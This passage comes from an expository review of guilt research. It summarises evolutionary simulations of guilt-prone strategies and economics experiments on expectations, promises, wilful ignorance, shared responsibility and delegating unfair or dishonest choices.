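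In the second model, an agent feels guilty only if its partner cooperated or also showed guilt. This is social guilt. Against a guiltless defector, a repenter with social guilt simply keeps defecting and both get 0. Over r rounds, such repenters have the advantage over both kinds of defector in the model when

c < γ < (r − 1)(b − c).

The upper limit arises because a repenter loses γ once and then gains b − c in every remaining round with another repenter. The lower limit arises from agents that feel guilty, lose γ and keep defecting, which Pereira and colleagues compare to pretending to feel guilty. If γ is less than c, these agents lose less by defecting than by cooperating, so γ must exceed c to deter them.

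With b = 2, c = 1 and ten rounds, the formula allows any γ between 1 and 9. But repenters were the most common type only when γ was between about 1.0 and 1.5, or between about 1 and 5 when b was 4. The formula compares repenters only with defectors. Unconditional cooperators never incur γ, so when γ is high they replace the repenters, and defectors then replace the cooperators.

Pereira and colleagues also tried thresholds between the two extremes. With G = 5 and ten rounds, a repenter defects six times before guilt makes it cooperate in the last four rounds. The upper limit on γ falls from 9 to 4 because fewer rounds of cooperation remain to offset the guilt. Repenters can still become common with such a threshold, but the population cooperates less.

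### When attending to a partner's guilt is costly

Social guilt requires an agent to find out how its partner feels, which takes effort. In *The evolutionary advantage of guilt*, Cimpeanu, Pereira and Han (2025) model this effort as a cost, γs, and put agents with social and non-social guilt in the same population, with six strategies in total. Agents with non-social guilt don't incur γs because they attend only to their own state.

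| Strategy | What it does | When it pays for guilt |
|---|---|---|
| Unemotional cooperator | Always cooperates | Never |
| Unemotional defector | Always defects | Never |
| Non-social guilty defector | Always defects | After every defection |
| Non-social repenter | Defects once, then cooperates | After its one defection |
| Social guilty defector | Always defects | After every defection, unless the partner is an unemotional defector |
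| Social repenter | Defects once, then cooperates; keeps defecting against an unemotional defector | After its one defection, unless the partner is an unemotional defector |

The social types also lose γs each time they defect, whether or not they feel guilty. With b = 3, c = 1, γ = 1.5 and γs = 0.1, the strategy on the left receives these totals over five rounds. The totals use the payoffs from the 2023 version by Cimpeanu and colleagues, because the matrix printed in 2025 also subtracts γs from the payoffs of non-social repenters, which contradicts the article's own definitions.

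| | Against an unemotional defector | Against a non-social repenter | Against a social repenter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unemotional defector | 0 | 12 | 0 |
| Non-social repenter | −5.5 | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| Social repenter | −0.5 | 6.4 | 6.4 |

In a large population, the strategy that earns more when two are equally common tends to replace the other. Social repenters earn more than defectors, with 6.4 − 0.5 = 5.9 against 0. Non-social repenters earn slightly more than social ones, 13 against 12.8, because they don't give up any payoff to check on other players. Defectors in turn earn more than non-social repenters, 12 against 1. The population can therefore cycle from defection to social guilt, to non-social guilt and back to defection, because checking is worthwhile only while defectors are present.

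Strategies spread by imitation. An agent compares its payoff with another's and copies the other's strategy with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−s × (other's payoff − own payoff))).

The number s is the strength of selection, which Cimpeanu and colleagues set to 1. At that value, an agent copies another with a probability of 50 percent if both earned the same, 73 percent if the other earned 1 more, and 27 percent if the other earned 1 less. Agents also occasionally switch to a random strategy, so a strategy that has died out can return.

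In a well-mixed population, anyone can meet anyone. Social repenters have the advantage over unemotional defectors there when

γ + (r + 1)γs < (r − 1)(b − c).

With ten rounds, b = 2, c = 1 and γ = 1.1, the social cost γs has to stay below about 0.72. This cost matters so much because a social repenter incurs it in every round against a defector, with no benefit in return. In simulations with 100 agents, non-social guilt did not evolve, and social guilt was most common when γ was close to c and γs was small. A larger b raised cooperation.

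### Neighbours and networks

The results change when agents meet only their neighbours. Cimpeanu and colleagues placed 900 agents on a square lattice, where each plays with and imitates the four next to it. They also used scale-free networks of 1,000 agents, in which a few hubs have many connections and most agents have few. Agents in these networks have four connections on average. Each run lasted a million steps, and they averaged the results over the last 100,000.

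Guilt-prone agents can cluster on a lattice, and the five-round game shows why this protects them. At a straight border between non-social repenters and unemotional defectors, a repenter has three neighbours like itself and one defector, so its total payoff per round is (3 × 6.5 − 5.5)/5 = 2.8. The defector opposite exploits one repenter and gets nothing from its three defector neighbours, for a total of 12/5 = 2.4. If the defector compares itself with that repenter, it becomes a repenter with probability 0.6. In a well-mixed population with equal numbers of both, a repenter would average 0.1 per round in each game and a defector 1.2.

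| Population | b = 2 | b = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Well-mixed | Social guilt common only if γ is near 1 and γs is small; no non-social guilt | Similar, with more cooperation |
| Lattice | Social repenters dominate for γ from about 1 to 8 if γs is 0 or 0.1 | Unemotional cooperators dominate over a wide range; social repenters dominate if γ is high |
| Scale-free | Much like the lattice; slightly less cooperation when γs is 0.5 | More cooperation than on the lattice; non-social guilt abundant |

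The best evidence that neighbourhoods help guilt survive comes from the lattice at b = 2, where repenters prevail over a range of γ many times wider than Pereira and colleagues found in well-mixed populations. Non-social guilt also survived on the lattice at some intermediate values of γ when being social reduced an agent's payoff, although it did best on scale-free networks. Clustering plays the same role here as the tendency of similar agents to meet does in Alger and Weibull's account of how a degree of morality evolves.

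The results for b = 4 on the lattice are harder to explain by guilt. At the same straight border, with b = 3, an unemotional cooperator would get 5 per round and the defector opposite it would get 3, a bigger lead than the repenters had. Neighbourhoods protect cooperation of any kind, and once the benefit is large enough, agents that never defect do better than agents that defect first and lose payoff for it. The case for guilt is stronger on scale-free networks, where Cimpeanu and colleagues attribute the extra cooperation at b = 4 to the success of non-social guilt.

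### From a surviving strategy to an emotion

A simulation of this kind can show that a strategy persists given certain costs and competitors. Rosenstock and O'Connor describe their results as conditional: guilt benefits the individual if relationships are long and guilt is hard to fake. Researchers who know more about early human life can check whether those conditions held. The results apply whether guilt spread through genes or culture, although imitation of successful neighbours is arguably a better model of cultural spread than of genetic spread.

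These models don't establish whether an agent feels guilt. A repenter is a rule for choosing between two actions, together with a number that the modeller subtracts from its payoff. Rosenstock and O'Connor reply that they don't have to show that guilt is the only way to produce apology and cooperation, just as a giraffe's long neck needs explaining even though giraffes could have found other ways to eat. They argue that since we know people feel guilt, it is enough to find conditions that favour it. This is a fair reply for people but not for machines, because we don't know whether machines feel guilt, and a program could follow the repenter's rule without feeling any. For artificial systems, Rosenstock and O'Connor claim only that the models show ways to stabilise guilt and cooperation.

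The results also depend on which strategies the modeller includes. In the models of Pereira and Cimpeanu and their colleagues, agents never make mistakes, and every agent that loses payoff through guilt starts by defecting on purpose, which is an odd way to model a conscience. Neither model includes grim trigger, a strategy that cooperates until its partner defects and then always defects. In the five-round game, grim trigger would earn 10 with its own kind and lose 1 to a defector, while a social repenter earns 6.4 and loses 0.5. Grim trigger may well do better, therefore, without any guilt.

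Rosenstock and O'Connor did include the grim trigger in some of their simulations. It helped guilt when apologizing reduced payoffs only slightly, because it hurt defectors and fakers most, but it displaced guilt when apologizing reduced payoffs a lot. In their model, guilt therefore withstands competition from the grim trigger only if the reduction is small and agents can tell sincere apologies from false ones.

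Social guilt depends even more on knowing what others feel. In the model of Cimpeanu and colleagues, a social agent gives up γs of its payoff and always knows whether its partner feels guilty. In *Employing AI to Better Understand Our Morals*, Pereira, Han and Lopes (2021) likewise treat an apology as an honest expression of guilt. None of the six strategies displays guilt without losing γ from its payoff. An agent that could display guilt without this loss and kept defecting would earn 12 from a social repenter in the five-round game, the same as an ordinary defector earns from a non-social repenter.

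Social repenters could tolerate some error in judging whether a partner is guilty. If a repenter judged its partner once, at the start of the five rounds, and always recognised other repenters, it would still have the advantage over defectors as long as it mistook no more than about a third of them for guilty. In Rosenstock and O'Connor's model, guilt-prone players can survive even when nine in ten fake apologies succeed, because fakers have to apologise after every defection and eventually one of their apologies fails.

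## Experiments with people: do they act on others' expectations?

Simulations can show when a tendency to feel guilty would survive, but not whether people make the choices that models of guilt predict. Laboratory tests have concentrated on belief-based guilt because, unlike the other two kinds, it predicts that a person will treat a partner better when she thinks he expects more of her. This is hard to test because experimenters can't observe what one player thinks another expects, and if they ask her, the belief she reports may be a result of her choice rather than a reason for it.

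### Promises and expectations

*Promises and Partnership* (Charness and Dufwenberg, 2006) tested the prediction on students at the University of California, Santa Barbara. The students played the trust game with payoffs of $5, $10 and $14, in the version where the first player can't always tell a betrayal from bad luck, because sharing gives that player only a 5/6 chance of $12.

In some sessions, one player could write the other a message before they chose. Afterwards, first players guessed what proportion of second players had shared. Second players guessed the average guess of the first players who had trusted, which measured the second players' second-order beliefs. A guess within five percentage points earned $5. In two treatments, both players got $7 instead of $5 if the first player did not trust the second.

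| Payoff without trust | Who could write | First players who trusted | Second players who shared | Sharing that second players thought first players expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 each | Nobody | 56% | 44% | 46% |
| $5 each | Second player | 74% | 67% | 64% |
| $5 each | First player | 67% | 39% | 58% |
| $7 each | Nobody | 23% | 25% | 44% |
| $7 each | Second player | 47% | 49% | 55% |

Each row covers between 42 and 49 pairs. Messages from second players increased trust, sharing and expectations. In every treatment, second players who shared gave higher guesses of how much sharing first players expected than those who grabbed. With no messages and $5 each, for example, the average guess was 54 percent among those who shared and 40 percent among those who grabbed. Belief-based guilt predicts this pattern, because a second player shares when her guilt sensitivity θ exceeds 0.4/q, where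 q is her estimate of the probability the first player assigns to her sharing.

Promises made the largest difference. Of the second players who promised to share, 79 percent did so, compared with 33 percent of those who could have written a promise but didn't. Their guesses about first players' expectations differed much less, at 63 and 55 percent. At those values of q, a player needs a θ of at least 0.63 to share after a promise and 0.73 without one. For expectations alone to explain the gap in sharing, almost half of the second players would need a θ between those two numbers. Some people may have promised because they already meant to share, which would explain part of the gap. The guesses may also understate how much a promise raised expectations, since they were about first players in general, not the one who received the promise.

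Belief-based guilt fits some of the other rows poorly. When first players wrote the messages, second players thought more was expected of them than when nobody wrote, but they shared slightly less. Sharing also fell when the payoff without trust rose from $5 to $7, from 44 to 25 percent without messages and from 67 to 49 percent with them. It should have increased if second players reasoned by psychological forward induction. A first player who gives up $7 must think the chance of sharing is at least 70 percent, so any θ above 0.57 would be enough to make the second player share, compared with 0.8 when the first player gives up $5.

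Charness and Dufwenberg argued that a dislike of lying could not explain why beliefs predict sharing when nobody has written anything. They also found that second players with the same guess were no more likely to share if they could send messages than if they could only receive them. *Comment on "Promises and Partnership"* reports a double-blind repetition, which tested whether students behaved well because the experimenters could see what they did. The results were statistically indistinguishable from the originals.

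### Does the belief cause the choice?

A second player who intends to share may assume that most people would do the same, and therefore that first players expect it. Her belief then follows from her choice, and the two would be correlated even if she cared nothing for the first player's expectations. Psychologists call this tendency to assume that others are like oneself the false-consensus effect. It can be reasonable, because if people do resemble one another, a person's own inclinations are evidence about everyone else's.

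*Testing Guilt Aversion* (Ellingsen, Johannesson and colleagues, 2007) avoided the problem by telling the deciding players what their partners had guessed. The partners didn't know that anyone would see their guesses, so they had no reason to exaggerate. A guilt-averse person should give more to a partner who expects more.

They ran three experiments with 455 students in Sweden and Norway. In the simplest, a dictator game, students in Stockholm divided 120 kronor, about $15, between themselves and another player, who could do nothing. In the second experiment, first players in Bergen could send 50 kroner, which the experimenters multiplied by five, and second players decided how much to return. The third used Charness and Dufwenberg's game without messages.

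| Experiment | Pairs analysed | What the deciding players did | Correlation with the partner's guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dictator game | 84 | Gave 24% on average | −0.08 |
| Trust game with returns | 88 | Returned 43% on average | 0.09 |
| Charness and Dufwenberg's game | 44 | 61% shared | −0.07 |

In the third experiment, the partners of those who shared guessed 42 percent on average, and the partners of those who grabbed guessed 46 percent. In Charness and Dufwenberg's own comparison, the figure was clearly higher for those who shared. Ellingsen and colleagues concluded that false consensus may explain the earlier correlations.

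This is good evidence against a strong effect of expectations among strangers, but samples of this size can't rule out a modest one. With 88 pairs, the result is still consistent with a true correlation of almost 0.3. The partners had also guessed how people in general would behave, so a decider could read a high guess as optimism about people rather than as a hope she was about to disappoint.

### Keeping one's word

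A promise commits the person who gives it and raises the expectations of the person who receives it. Vanberg (2008) separated these two effects in *Why Do People Keep Their Promises?* by switching partners.

Vanberg had 192 students in Jena exchange short messages in pairs. A random draw then decided which member of each pair would be the dictator, who faced the same choice as Charness and Dufwenberg's second players, but in euros. In half of the pairs, Vanberg gave the dictator a new partner from another pair. The dictator knew about the switch and could read the new partner's earlier conversation. The partner did not know about the switch, so someone who had received a promise expected as much from a new dictator as from the person who had made it.

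Four out of five participants promised to share. The table shows how they behaved as dictators. The middle row gives their second-order beliefs on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means that a participant thought their partner was certain they would share.

| Dictators who had promised to share | Same partner | New partner with a promise from someone else | New partner with no promise |
|---|---|---|---|
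| Number of decisions | 309 | 238 | 56 |
| Average second-order belief | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.62 |
| Shared | 73% | 54% | 52% |

Dictators shared much more often with the person they had made a promise to, although belief-based guilt predicts nearly the same behaviour in the first two columns, because the partners' expectations were nearly the same. Vanberg treated each of his six sessions as a single observation, since the same people played eight rounds. His test statistic implies that the difference went the same way in all six.

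The last two columns are a more direct test of expectations. New partners who had received a promise clearly expected more than those who had not, and the dictators knew it, yet the rate of sharing hardly changed. Dictators who had made no promises also shared at nearly the same rate with both groups, 54 percent of the time with new partners who had received a promise and 56 percent with those who had not.

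These results suggest that people dislike breaking their word, whatever the other person expects. But a dictator may also feel that hopes raised by a stranger's promise are the stranger's responsibility. Battigalli and Dufwenberg's definition of belief-based guilt doesn't make this distinction, since it counts every expectation a player could have met, no matter who created it.

Later experiments, several of which Stringhi reviews, have not settled the matter. In *Promises and Expectations*, Ederer and Stremitzer (2017) varied second-order beliefs exogenously and found that people who had made a promise did try not to disappoint the other person. They proposed a theory of conditional guilt, in which expectations matter to people who have made a promise. This theory would fit Vanberg's data fairly well. Di Bartolomeo and colleagues found support for the commitment explanation in 2019 and for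 the expectation explanation in 2023.

### Expectations that are too high

The 2007 theory sets no limit on the expectations that a guilt-prone player will try to meet, but real people seem to have one. *Guilt Aversion in (New) Games* (Attanasi, Rimbaud and Villeval, 2023) cites three studies in which people were less generous when the other person's expectations were very low or very high than when they were moderate.

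In an experiment in Innsbruck, 108 students each divided €16 between themselves and a stranger. They stated in advance how much they would give for every amount the stranger might expect. The average gift was largest, at €3.75, when the stranger expected half, and it declined when the stranger expected more. Across the whole range, gifts and expectations were uncorrelated.

The average concealed large differences between people. About 18 percent gave more when the recipient expected more, and 20 percent gave less. Another 20 percent gave more up to some point, often an equal split, and then less. People may give less when more is expected in order to punish greed. Some givers may also enjoy surprising a recipient who expects little, but that would not explain why one person's gifts first rise and then fall.

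Excessive expectations cannot have hidden much guilt in the dictator game of Ellingsen and colleagues. If giving rose with expectations and then fell when they became excessive, the two effects would cancel out, which could explain the missing correlation. But only six recipients expected more than half, and leaving them out gave a correlation of −0.01.

### Guilt-averse and reciprocal people

Opposite motives could also cancel out. Higher expectations give guilt-averse partners more reason to share and reciprocal partners less, so the average behaviour of a population with similar numbers of both might not respond to expectations at all.

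In *Guilt-Averse or Reciprocal?* (2016), Engler, Kerschbamer and Page tested this idea with 70 second players at an Australian university. The first player could send $3 of his $10, which the experimenters multiplied by five. The second player then had a 50, 70 or 90 percent chance of being able to return any part of the $15. A higher probability should make the first player expect more back. Estimates from 40 neutral observers implied that he could expect to get back $1.86, $2.78 and $3.67 in the three cases. Second players who were able to return money gave back $3.30, $3.60 and $3.60.

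Nineteen of the 70 returned nothing or almost nothing. Engler and colleagues fitted a statistical model to the others' choices and classified nearly half of them as guilt-averse and about a quarter as reciprocal. But the estimated reactions were small. Raising the probability from 50 to 90 percent increased the guilt-averse type's return by about 28 cents and reduced the reciprocal type's by about 96 cents. Engler and colleagues therefore found little support for the idea that the two types' reactions had cancelled each other out in earlier studies.

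Their experiment is a better test of the intuition behind belief-based guilt than of the exact theory, as they acknowledge. Suppose the game has a 90 percent chance of continuing, and the first player hopes for $10 if it does. He expects $9 on average, so a return of $9 does not disappoint him. But if he foresees that return, he expects only $8.10, and so on. With perfectly logical players, the return shrinks to nothing, however guilt-prone the second player is.

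Some studies find many more people who respond to expectations. In *Disclosure of Belief-Dependent Preferences in a Trust Game*, Attanasi, Battigalli and colleagues (2022) had 320 students at Bocconi University play a trust game. They asked the 160 second players to imagine having taken all €4 and left their partner with nothing. The players then said how much they would give back if their partner had thought there was no chance that they would share, a 10 percent chance, and so on up to certainty.

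| What the answers suggest | Second players |
|---|---|
| Mainly guilt: more back to a partner who expected more | 88 |
| Mainly reciprocity: less back to a partner who expected more | 26 |
| Guilt at high expectations, reciprocity at low ones | 8 |
| The same positive amount whatever she expected | 14 |
| Nothing back | 24 |

Second players with a higher estimated sensitivity to guilt shared more often when real money was at stake. The students' answers therefore predicted behaviour, even though no money depended on them and a list of eleven expectations tends to encourage people to respond to them. When Attanasi and colleagues showed the answers to the first players, trust and sharing both rose in pairs with a highly guilt-prone second player. This is what should happen if the answers reveal a real motive and first players recognise it.

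The 2023 study by Attanasi, Rimbaud and Villeval also found a substantial guilt-averse group. It used games with three players, who started with €17, €10 and €3. The first player could entrust the second with €2.50, taken from her own money or from the third player's. The second player then either kept most of it or passed it all on. The experimenters doubled whatever he passed on and gave it to the first or third player, depending on the game. This let them vary whose money was at risk and who stood to gain. Second players could make their choice depend on what one of the other two expected.

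About 26 percent of second players behaved as belief-based guilt predicts, and fewer than 5 percent behaved as inequality aversion predicts. But second players responded just as strongly to the expectations of a player who had nothing at stake. In the 2007 theory, nobody can feel guilty towards such a player, because her payoff never changes and so cannot be less than she expected. Attanasi, Rimbaud and Villeval conclude that the role of being trusted triggers guilt, and that people want to live up to what others expect them to do even when only a third person would suffer. An extra treatment, in which second players already knew what the other player expected, gave the same results, so they were probably not just using one player's beliefs to guess another's. They may still have treated anyone's expectations as a clue to what is normal, and wanted to do the normal thing.

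Chang and colleagues (2011) scanned people's brains while they decided how much of a partner's investment to return. When participants returned what they thought the partner expected, the insula and several other regions were more active. When they kept more for themselves, areas linked to reward, such as the nucleus accumbens, were more active. This fits the idea that people meet expectations to avoid an unpleasant feeling. But the insula is active in many situations unrelated to guilt, and the scans do not show whether a participant's belief led to her choice or followed from it.

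### Doubling what the first player can lose

Stringhi (2026) changed the payoffs rather than beliefs. In his basic game, sharing gives both players €8, while taking gives the second player €11 and the first nothing. In the other treatment, he doubled only the first player's amounts. The 128 participants, half of them second players, each played eight rounds, each with a different partner.

Taking gains the second player €3 in both treatments. If the first player thinks she will share with probability q, taking lets him down by 8q euros in the basic game and 16q euros in the doubled one. Under belief-based guilt, she therefore shares when θ exceeds 3/(8q) in the basic game and 3/(16q) in the doubled one.

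Sharing should be at least as common after the doubling, even though a lower q could in principle offset it. A sensible first player who cares only about money trusts the second player only if q is at least one half. This holds in both treatments, because doubling his amounts also doubles what he gives up by trusting. For any q between one half and one, the θ she needs in order to share lies between 0.375 and 0.75 in the basic game, and between 0.19 and 0.375 in the doubled one.

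Inequality aversion has the opposite effect. In the basic game, sharing makes the players equal and taking puts her €11 ahead, so she shares if β exceeds 3/11, or 0.27. In the doubled game, sharing leaves her €8 behind. If she puts weight α on being behind, she shares only if β exceeds (3 + 8α)/11. The table adds the other motives in this literature and assumes that Homo moralis is equally likely to be in either role.

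| Motive | Shares in the basic game if | Shares in the doubled game if | Predicted change in sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief-based guilt | θ > 3/(8q) | θ > 3/(16q) | Up |
| Guilt as inequality aversion, with envy | β > 0.27 | β > 0.27 + 0.73α | Down |
| Flat cost of taking | γ > 3 | γ > 3 | None |
| Altruism | α > 0.38 | α > 0.19 | Up |
| Homo moralis | κ > 0.38 | κ > 0.19 | Up |

(For altruism, α is the weight on the partner's payoff.)

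Sharing fell from 44.1 to 20.3 percent. First players seem to have anticipated this, since the proportion who trusted fell from 34.4 to 14.1 percent. The sharing they expected fell from 30 to 20 percent, and second players' estimates of that expectation fell from 35 to 20 percent. Of the motives in the table, only inequality aversion predicts this result.

The average second-order beliefs were well below the one half that the theory requires, which complicates the result. At face value, they imply that taking would have let the first player down by about €2.80 in the basic game and €3.20 in the doubled one. Belief-based guilt would then predict only slightly more sharing in the doubled game, which is a weaker test than Stringhi intended. The first round is more informative because expectations had not yet fallen so far. By the second players' own estimates, taking in that round would have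 let the first player down by €2.97 in the basic game and €4.68 in the doubled one, yet 44 percent shared in the basic game and only 16 percent in the doubled one. This is hard to reconcile with guilt about disappointing people.

The same data show the familiar pattern that second players who thought their partners expected more sharing were more likely to share, with a rank correlation of 0.45. Stringhi notes that belief-based guilt predicts this correlation and inequality aversion does not. But sharing fell when the potential disappointment grew, so the correlation looks more like false consensus than guilt.

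Inequality aversion does not describe most individuals very well either. Stringhi also sorted the 64 second players by pattern of behaviour. Nine behaved as inequality aversion predicts and one as belief-based guilt predicts, while 25 always took and seven always shared. The remaining 22 fitted none of these patterns.

The contrast with the three-player experiment may arise partly because the games differ. In Stringhi's basic game, sharing produces perfect equality, and the doubling removes it. In the games of Attanasi, Rimbaud and Villeval, nothing the players did could make any two of them equal or change who was richest, so people who like equal splits had little chance to act on that preference. The method of classification also matters. Attanasi, Rimbaud and Villeval asked second players to respond to different expectations, which allows guilt to show in their choices, whereas Stringhi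 varied the stakes.

### The evidence for each kind of guilt

The evidence for belief-based guilt depends heavily on how the other person's expectation arose. It is strongest when a player has raised the expectation herself by making a promise, although a plain reluctance to break one's word explains much of the same behaviour. When an experimenter reports a stranger's expectation, the average effect is close to zero. A minority of people, from about a fifth to a half depending on the method, do seem to follow expectations consistently. The Dutch estimate that people would pay 0.40 to 0.80 euro to avoid disappointing someone by one euro should therefore not be treated as a fixed value for people in general. Engler and colleagues also note that a study by the researchers behind that estimate, Bellemare, Sebald and Strobel, found signs of false consensus.

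A different type of study supports guilt as inequality aversion. Van Leeuwen and Alger (2024) estimated several motives together from the choices of 112 people. Their estimates were 0.16 for envy (α, the weight on being behind), 0.24 for guilt as inequality aversion (β, the weight on being ahead) and 0.10 for the degree of morality (κ), slightly below the average of 0.13 given earlier, which is another of their estimates. Fehr and Schmidt had assumed that people mind being behind at least as much as being ahead, but these estimates suggest that people mind being ahead more.

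In the donation game with b = 3 and c = 1, neither β = 0.24 nor κ = 0.10 would make Ann cooperate by itself, since the thresholds are 0.25 and 0.33. Together they might, if the motives simply add up. When Bob cooperates, defecting is then worth 0.9 × 3 − 0.24 × 4 = 1.74 to her, which is less than the 2 she gets by cooperating. When Bob defects, she defects too, so moderate amounts of two motives can produce someone who helps only those who help her.

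The same estimates fit Stringhi's results reasonably well. A β of 0.24 is just below the 0.27 needed to share in his basic game, where slightly less than half of second players shared. With α at 0.16, the β needed to share rises to 0.39 in the doubled game. But the fall in sharing comes entirely from α, so it is little evidence about guilt in the sense of β.

These experiments test guilt as a penalty after defection less than any other kind of guilt. Vanberg's dictators behaved as if breaking a promise carried a penalty that did not depend on anyone's expectations, which resembles a flat penalty. But it applied to breaking their word, not to selfishness in general, and it influenced them before they acted, whereas agents in the evolutionary models are penalised after they defect. The closest laboratory parallel is the hypothetical question at Bocconi, where 136 of the 160 second players said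 they would give something back after taking everything. Even there, the money would go to the person they had wronged, whereas a simulated agent's penalty benefits nobody. Most of them would also have paid more to a partner who had expected more, so the penalty was not flat.

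## Experiments with people: shared decisions, delegation and machines

The players in most of those experiments decided alone and knew how their choices would affect the other person. In ordinary life, people often don't know whom they are harming, decide as part of a group, or have someone else carry out the decision. Economists have tested all of these situations by recording how selfishly people behave and whom the victims punish. In a few studies they also ask people how guilty they feel, but they rarely measure guilt in any of the three formal senses.

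### Choosing not to know

*Four Types of Moral Wriggle Room* (Spiekermann, 2013) describes an experiment in which Dana, Weber and Kuang (2007) gave people an easy way to avoid learning about harm. In the basic version, a dictator chose between option A, which gave her $6 and a stranger $1, and option B, which gave both $5. Seventy-four percent of dictators chose B.

In another version, the dictator still got $6 from A and $5 from B, but there was an even chance that the stranger's amounts were swapped, so that A gave him $5 and B gave him $1. She could click a button to find out for free. Forty-four percent of dictators did not click, and 86 percent of those chose A. Of those who clicked and learned that A would hurt the stranger, only 25 percent chose it.

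A dictator who cares what the stranger gets should click, because she might learn that she can take the $6 without hurting him. Dana, Weber and Kuang concluded that some people's preference for fairness is illusory. Spiekermann and a colleague suggest instead that people may sincerely believe fairness requires a sacrifice only when they know that their choice will do harm. That is possible, but the belief is very convenient for a dictator who chose not to click, since she could easily have found out whether her choice would do harm.

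The result itself is well supported. Larson and Capra's *Exploiting moral wiggle room* (2009) confirmed it in a double-blind experiment that also controlled for other explanations, and the 20-country study by Molho, Soraperra and colleagues found the same tendency.

### Sharing the decision

Dana, Weber and Kuang also tried a version with two dictators, in which the stranger got the low amount only if both chose the selfish option. The share of selfish choices rose from 26 percent with one dictator to 65 percent with two. Either dictator could still have protected the stranger without the other's help, so neither could claim to be powerless.

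That comparison included very few people. Kirchkamp and Strobel (2018), in *Sharing Responsibility with a Machine*, repeated it in Jena with about 60 dictators in each treatment and found a smaller, statistically insignificant increase. They also asked the dictators to rate their responsibility and guilt on scales from 0 to 100. Those who shared the decision felt 14 points less responsible for the outcome than those who decided alone, but expected to feel only 5 points less guilty about an unequal split, with a confidence interval from 16 points less to 6 points more. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether sharing a decision reduces guilt.

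Other evidence suggests that people do less to make amends when they share the fault. In an experiment by Yu and colleagues (2014), cited in *Contributions of insula and superior temporal sulcus to interpersonal guilt and responsibility*, participants could take on part of the pain that a mistake had caused their partner. They took on more when the mistake was theirs alone than when both players had made one.

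In many groups, unlike in these pairs, one person's restraint does not change the outcome. Falk, Neuber and Szech (2019), in *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes*, studied such groups by offering people €10 to have a healthy mouse killed. The mice were surplus laboratory animals that would otherwise have been gassed, though participants learned this only afterwards. In one treatment, each of 124 people decided about one mouse. In the other, 128 people decided in groups of eight, with eight mice per group, and all eight mice died if even one person took the money.

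Significantly more people took the money when they were in groups, and every mouse in the group treatment died. Participants who thought their choice was more likely to decide the outcome were less likely to choose killing.

This behaviour is easier to defend than that of the paired dictators. If each of the other seven members spares the mice with probability 0.5, one person's restraint saves them less than 1 percent of the time. At 0.9, it saves them only 48 percent of the time. Someone deciding alone can save one mouse, and a group member's restraint saves more than that on average only if the probability is above about 0.74. Someone who judges acts by their consequences could therefore reasonably refuse the money when deciding alone and take it in a group. But if everyone reasons this way, all the mice die, as the fish did in the lake example.

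Falk and colleagues found the same effect when people chose between €10 for themselves and a €15 donation to a charity for children with cancer. People became more selfish with repetition in the group version but not in the individual one. When group members chose in turn, almost nobody gave up the money once an earlier member had taken it.

Falk and colleagues think similar reasoning affects markets, where a buyer can tell himself that somebody else would buy if he did not. *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes* (2016), an article from HCEO, an economics research network at the University of Chicago, reports that Falk and Szech found in 2013 that people behaved less ethically when they made the choice between mice and money in a market.

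### Passing the decision on

Bartling and Fischbacher (2012), in *Shifting the Blame*, tested whether delegating a decision protects a person from blame. In groups of four, a dictator could give everyone 5 points, or give herself and a second player 9 points each and the two receivers 1 each. She could also delegate the choice to the second player, who gained just as much from the unfair split. One receiver could then spend a point to take up to seven points from the others. The table shows the average number of points receivers took away after an unfair split.

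| How the unfair split came about | Taken from the dictator | Taken from the second player |
|---|---|---|
| The dictator chose it | 4.27 | 0.75 |
| The dictator delegated and the second player chose it | 1.31 | 3.96 |
| The dictator left the choice to a die | 2.98 | 0.68 |
| The dictator could only be fair or delegate, and the second player chose it | 1.53 | 2.85 |

Delegating to a person moved most of the punishment to that person. Leaving the choice to a die reduced dictators' punishment less, though dictators in that treatment still lost fewer than the 4.64 points they lost for choosing the unfair split themselves.

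Dictators seem to have anticipated this. The share who delegated was 17 percent when receivers could not punish and 56 percent when they could. Under the threat of punishment, delegating also earned dictators the most, an average of 5.93 points, compared with 4.80 for choosing the fair split and 4.73 for the unfair one. When players repeated the game with changing partners, delegation rose from 53 percent in the first five rounds to 66 percent in the last five, and receivers continued to spare the delegators.

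However, the option to delegate did not make outcomes less fair when punishment was possible. The split was unfair in 39 percent of groups with the option and 38 percent without it, because most second players who received the decision chose the fair split. Without punishment, the figures were 80 and 65 percent, but with only about 35 groups in each treatment, this difference could be due to chance.

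To explain whom people punish, Bartling and Fischbacher proposed a measure of responsibility based on how much each player raised the probability of the unfair split. Other students guessed, on average, that 49 percent of dictators delegated, that 38 percent of the remaining dictators chose the unfair split, and that 34 percent of second players did. The probability of an unfair split before anyone moves is then 0.51 × 0.38 + 0.49 × 0.34 = 0.36. Delegating lowers it to 0.34, so the dictator has no responsibility, and a second player who then chooses the unfair split has all of it. If the dictator cannot choose the unfair split herself, delegating raises the probability, and she has about a fifth of the responsibility.

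This measure of responsibility accounted for 42 percent of the variation in punishment. Inequality aversion accounted for only 21 percent, because it predicts that receivers will punish anyone who is ahead, whoever made the choice. The unkindness of each player's intentions accounted for 29 percent, and the product of inequality and intention for 37 percent, only slightly less than the responsibility measure. The responsibility measure also underpredicts the punishment of delegators. Averaged over the students' individual guesses, it gives a delegating dictator 2 percent of the responsibility for an unfair split, but receivers gave her a quarter of the punishment they assigned to the two players.

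An experiment by Coffman (2011), which Bartling and Fischbacher discuss, suggests that people also respond to indirectness itself. A dictator could take $10 from an intermediary who would otherwise have had to share it with a poorer player. Taking the money left the intermediary with nothing to share, so the dictator had plainly caused the result, but an observer still punished this dictator less than one who had refused to share.

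Punishment shows how others assign blame, which may differ from how guilty the delegator feels. *Do I care if others lie?* (Kandul and Kirchkamp, 2016) gives more direct evidence of the delegator's feelings, from an experiment in which people could delegate a lie. Two senders knew which of five boxes contained money, and one of them told a receiver which box to open. Senders could ask for the other sender's message to be sent instead of their own. When the senders' prize and the receiver's prize were in different boxes, 79 percent of the senders' messages were lies, and 31 percent of senders asked for the other's message to be sent. When a single box held all the prizes, 10 percent asked.

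Of the senders who had written a truthful message, 47 percent delegated, compared with 27 percent of those who had written a lie. A truthful sender who delegated could avoid lying herself and still profit, since the other sender would probably lie. Afterwards, the senders could give some of their winnings to a different receiver. Kandul and Kirchkamp expected delegating to reduce the urge to make amends, but senders who delegated gave more. Perhaps delegating a lie does not remove the guilt, or perhaps people who are more prone to guilt are more likely to delegate.

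### What each kind of guilt predicts

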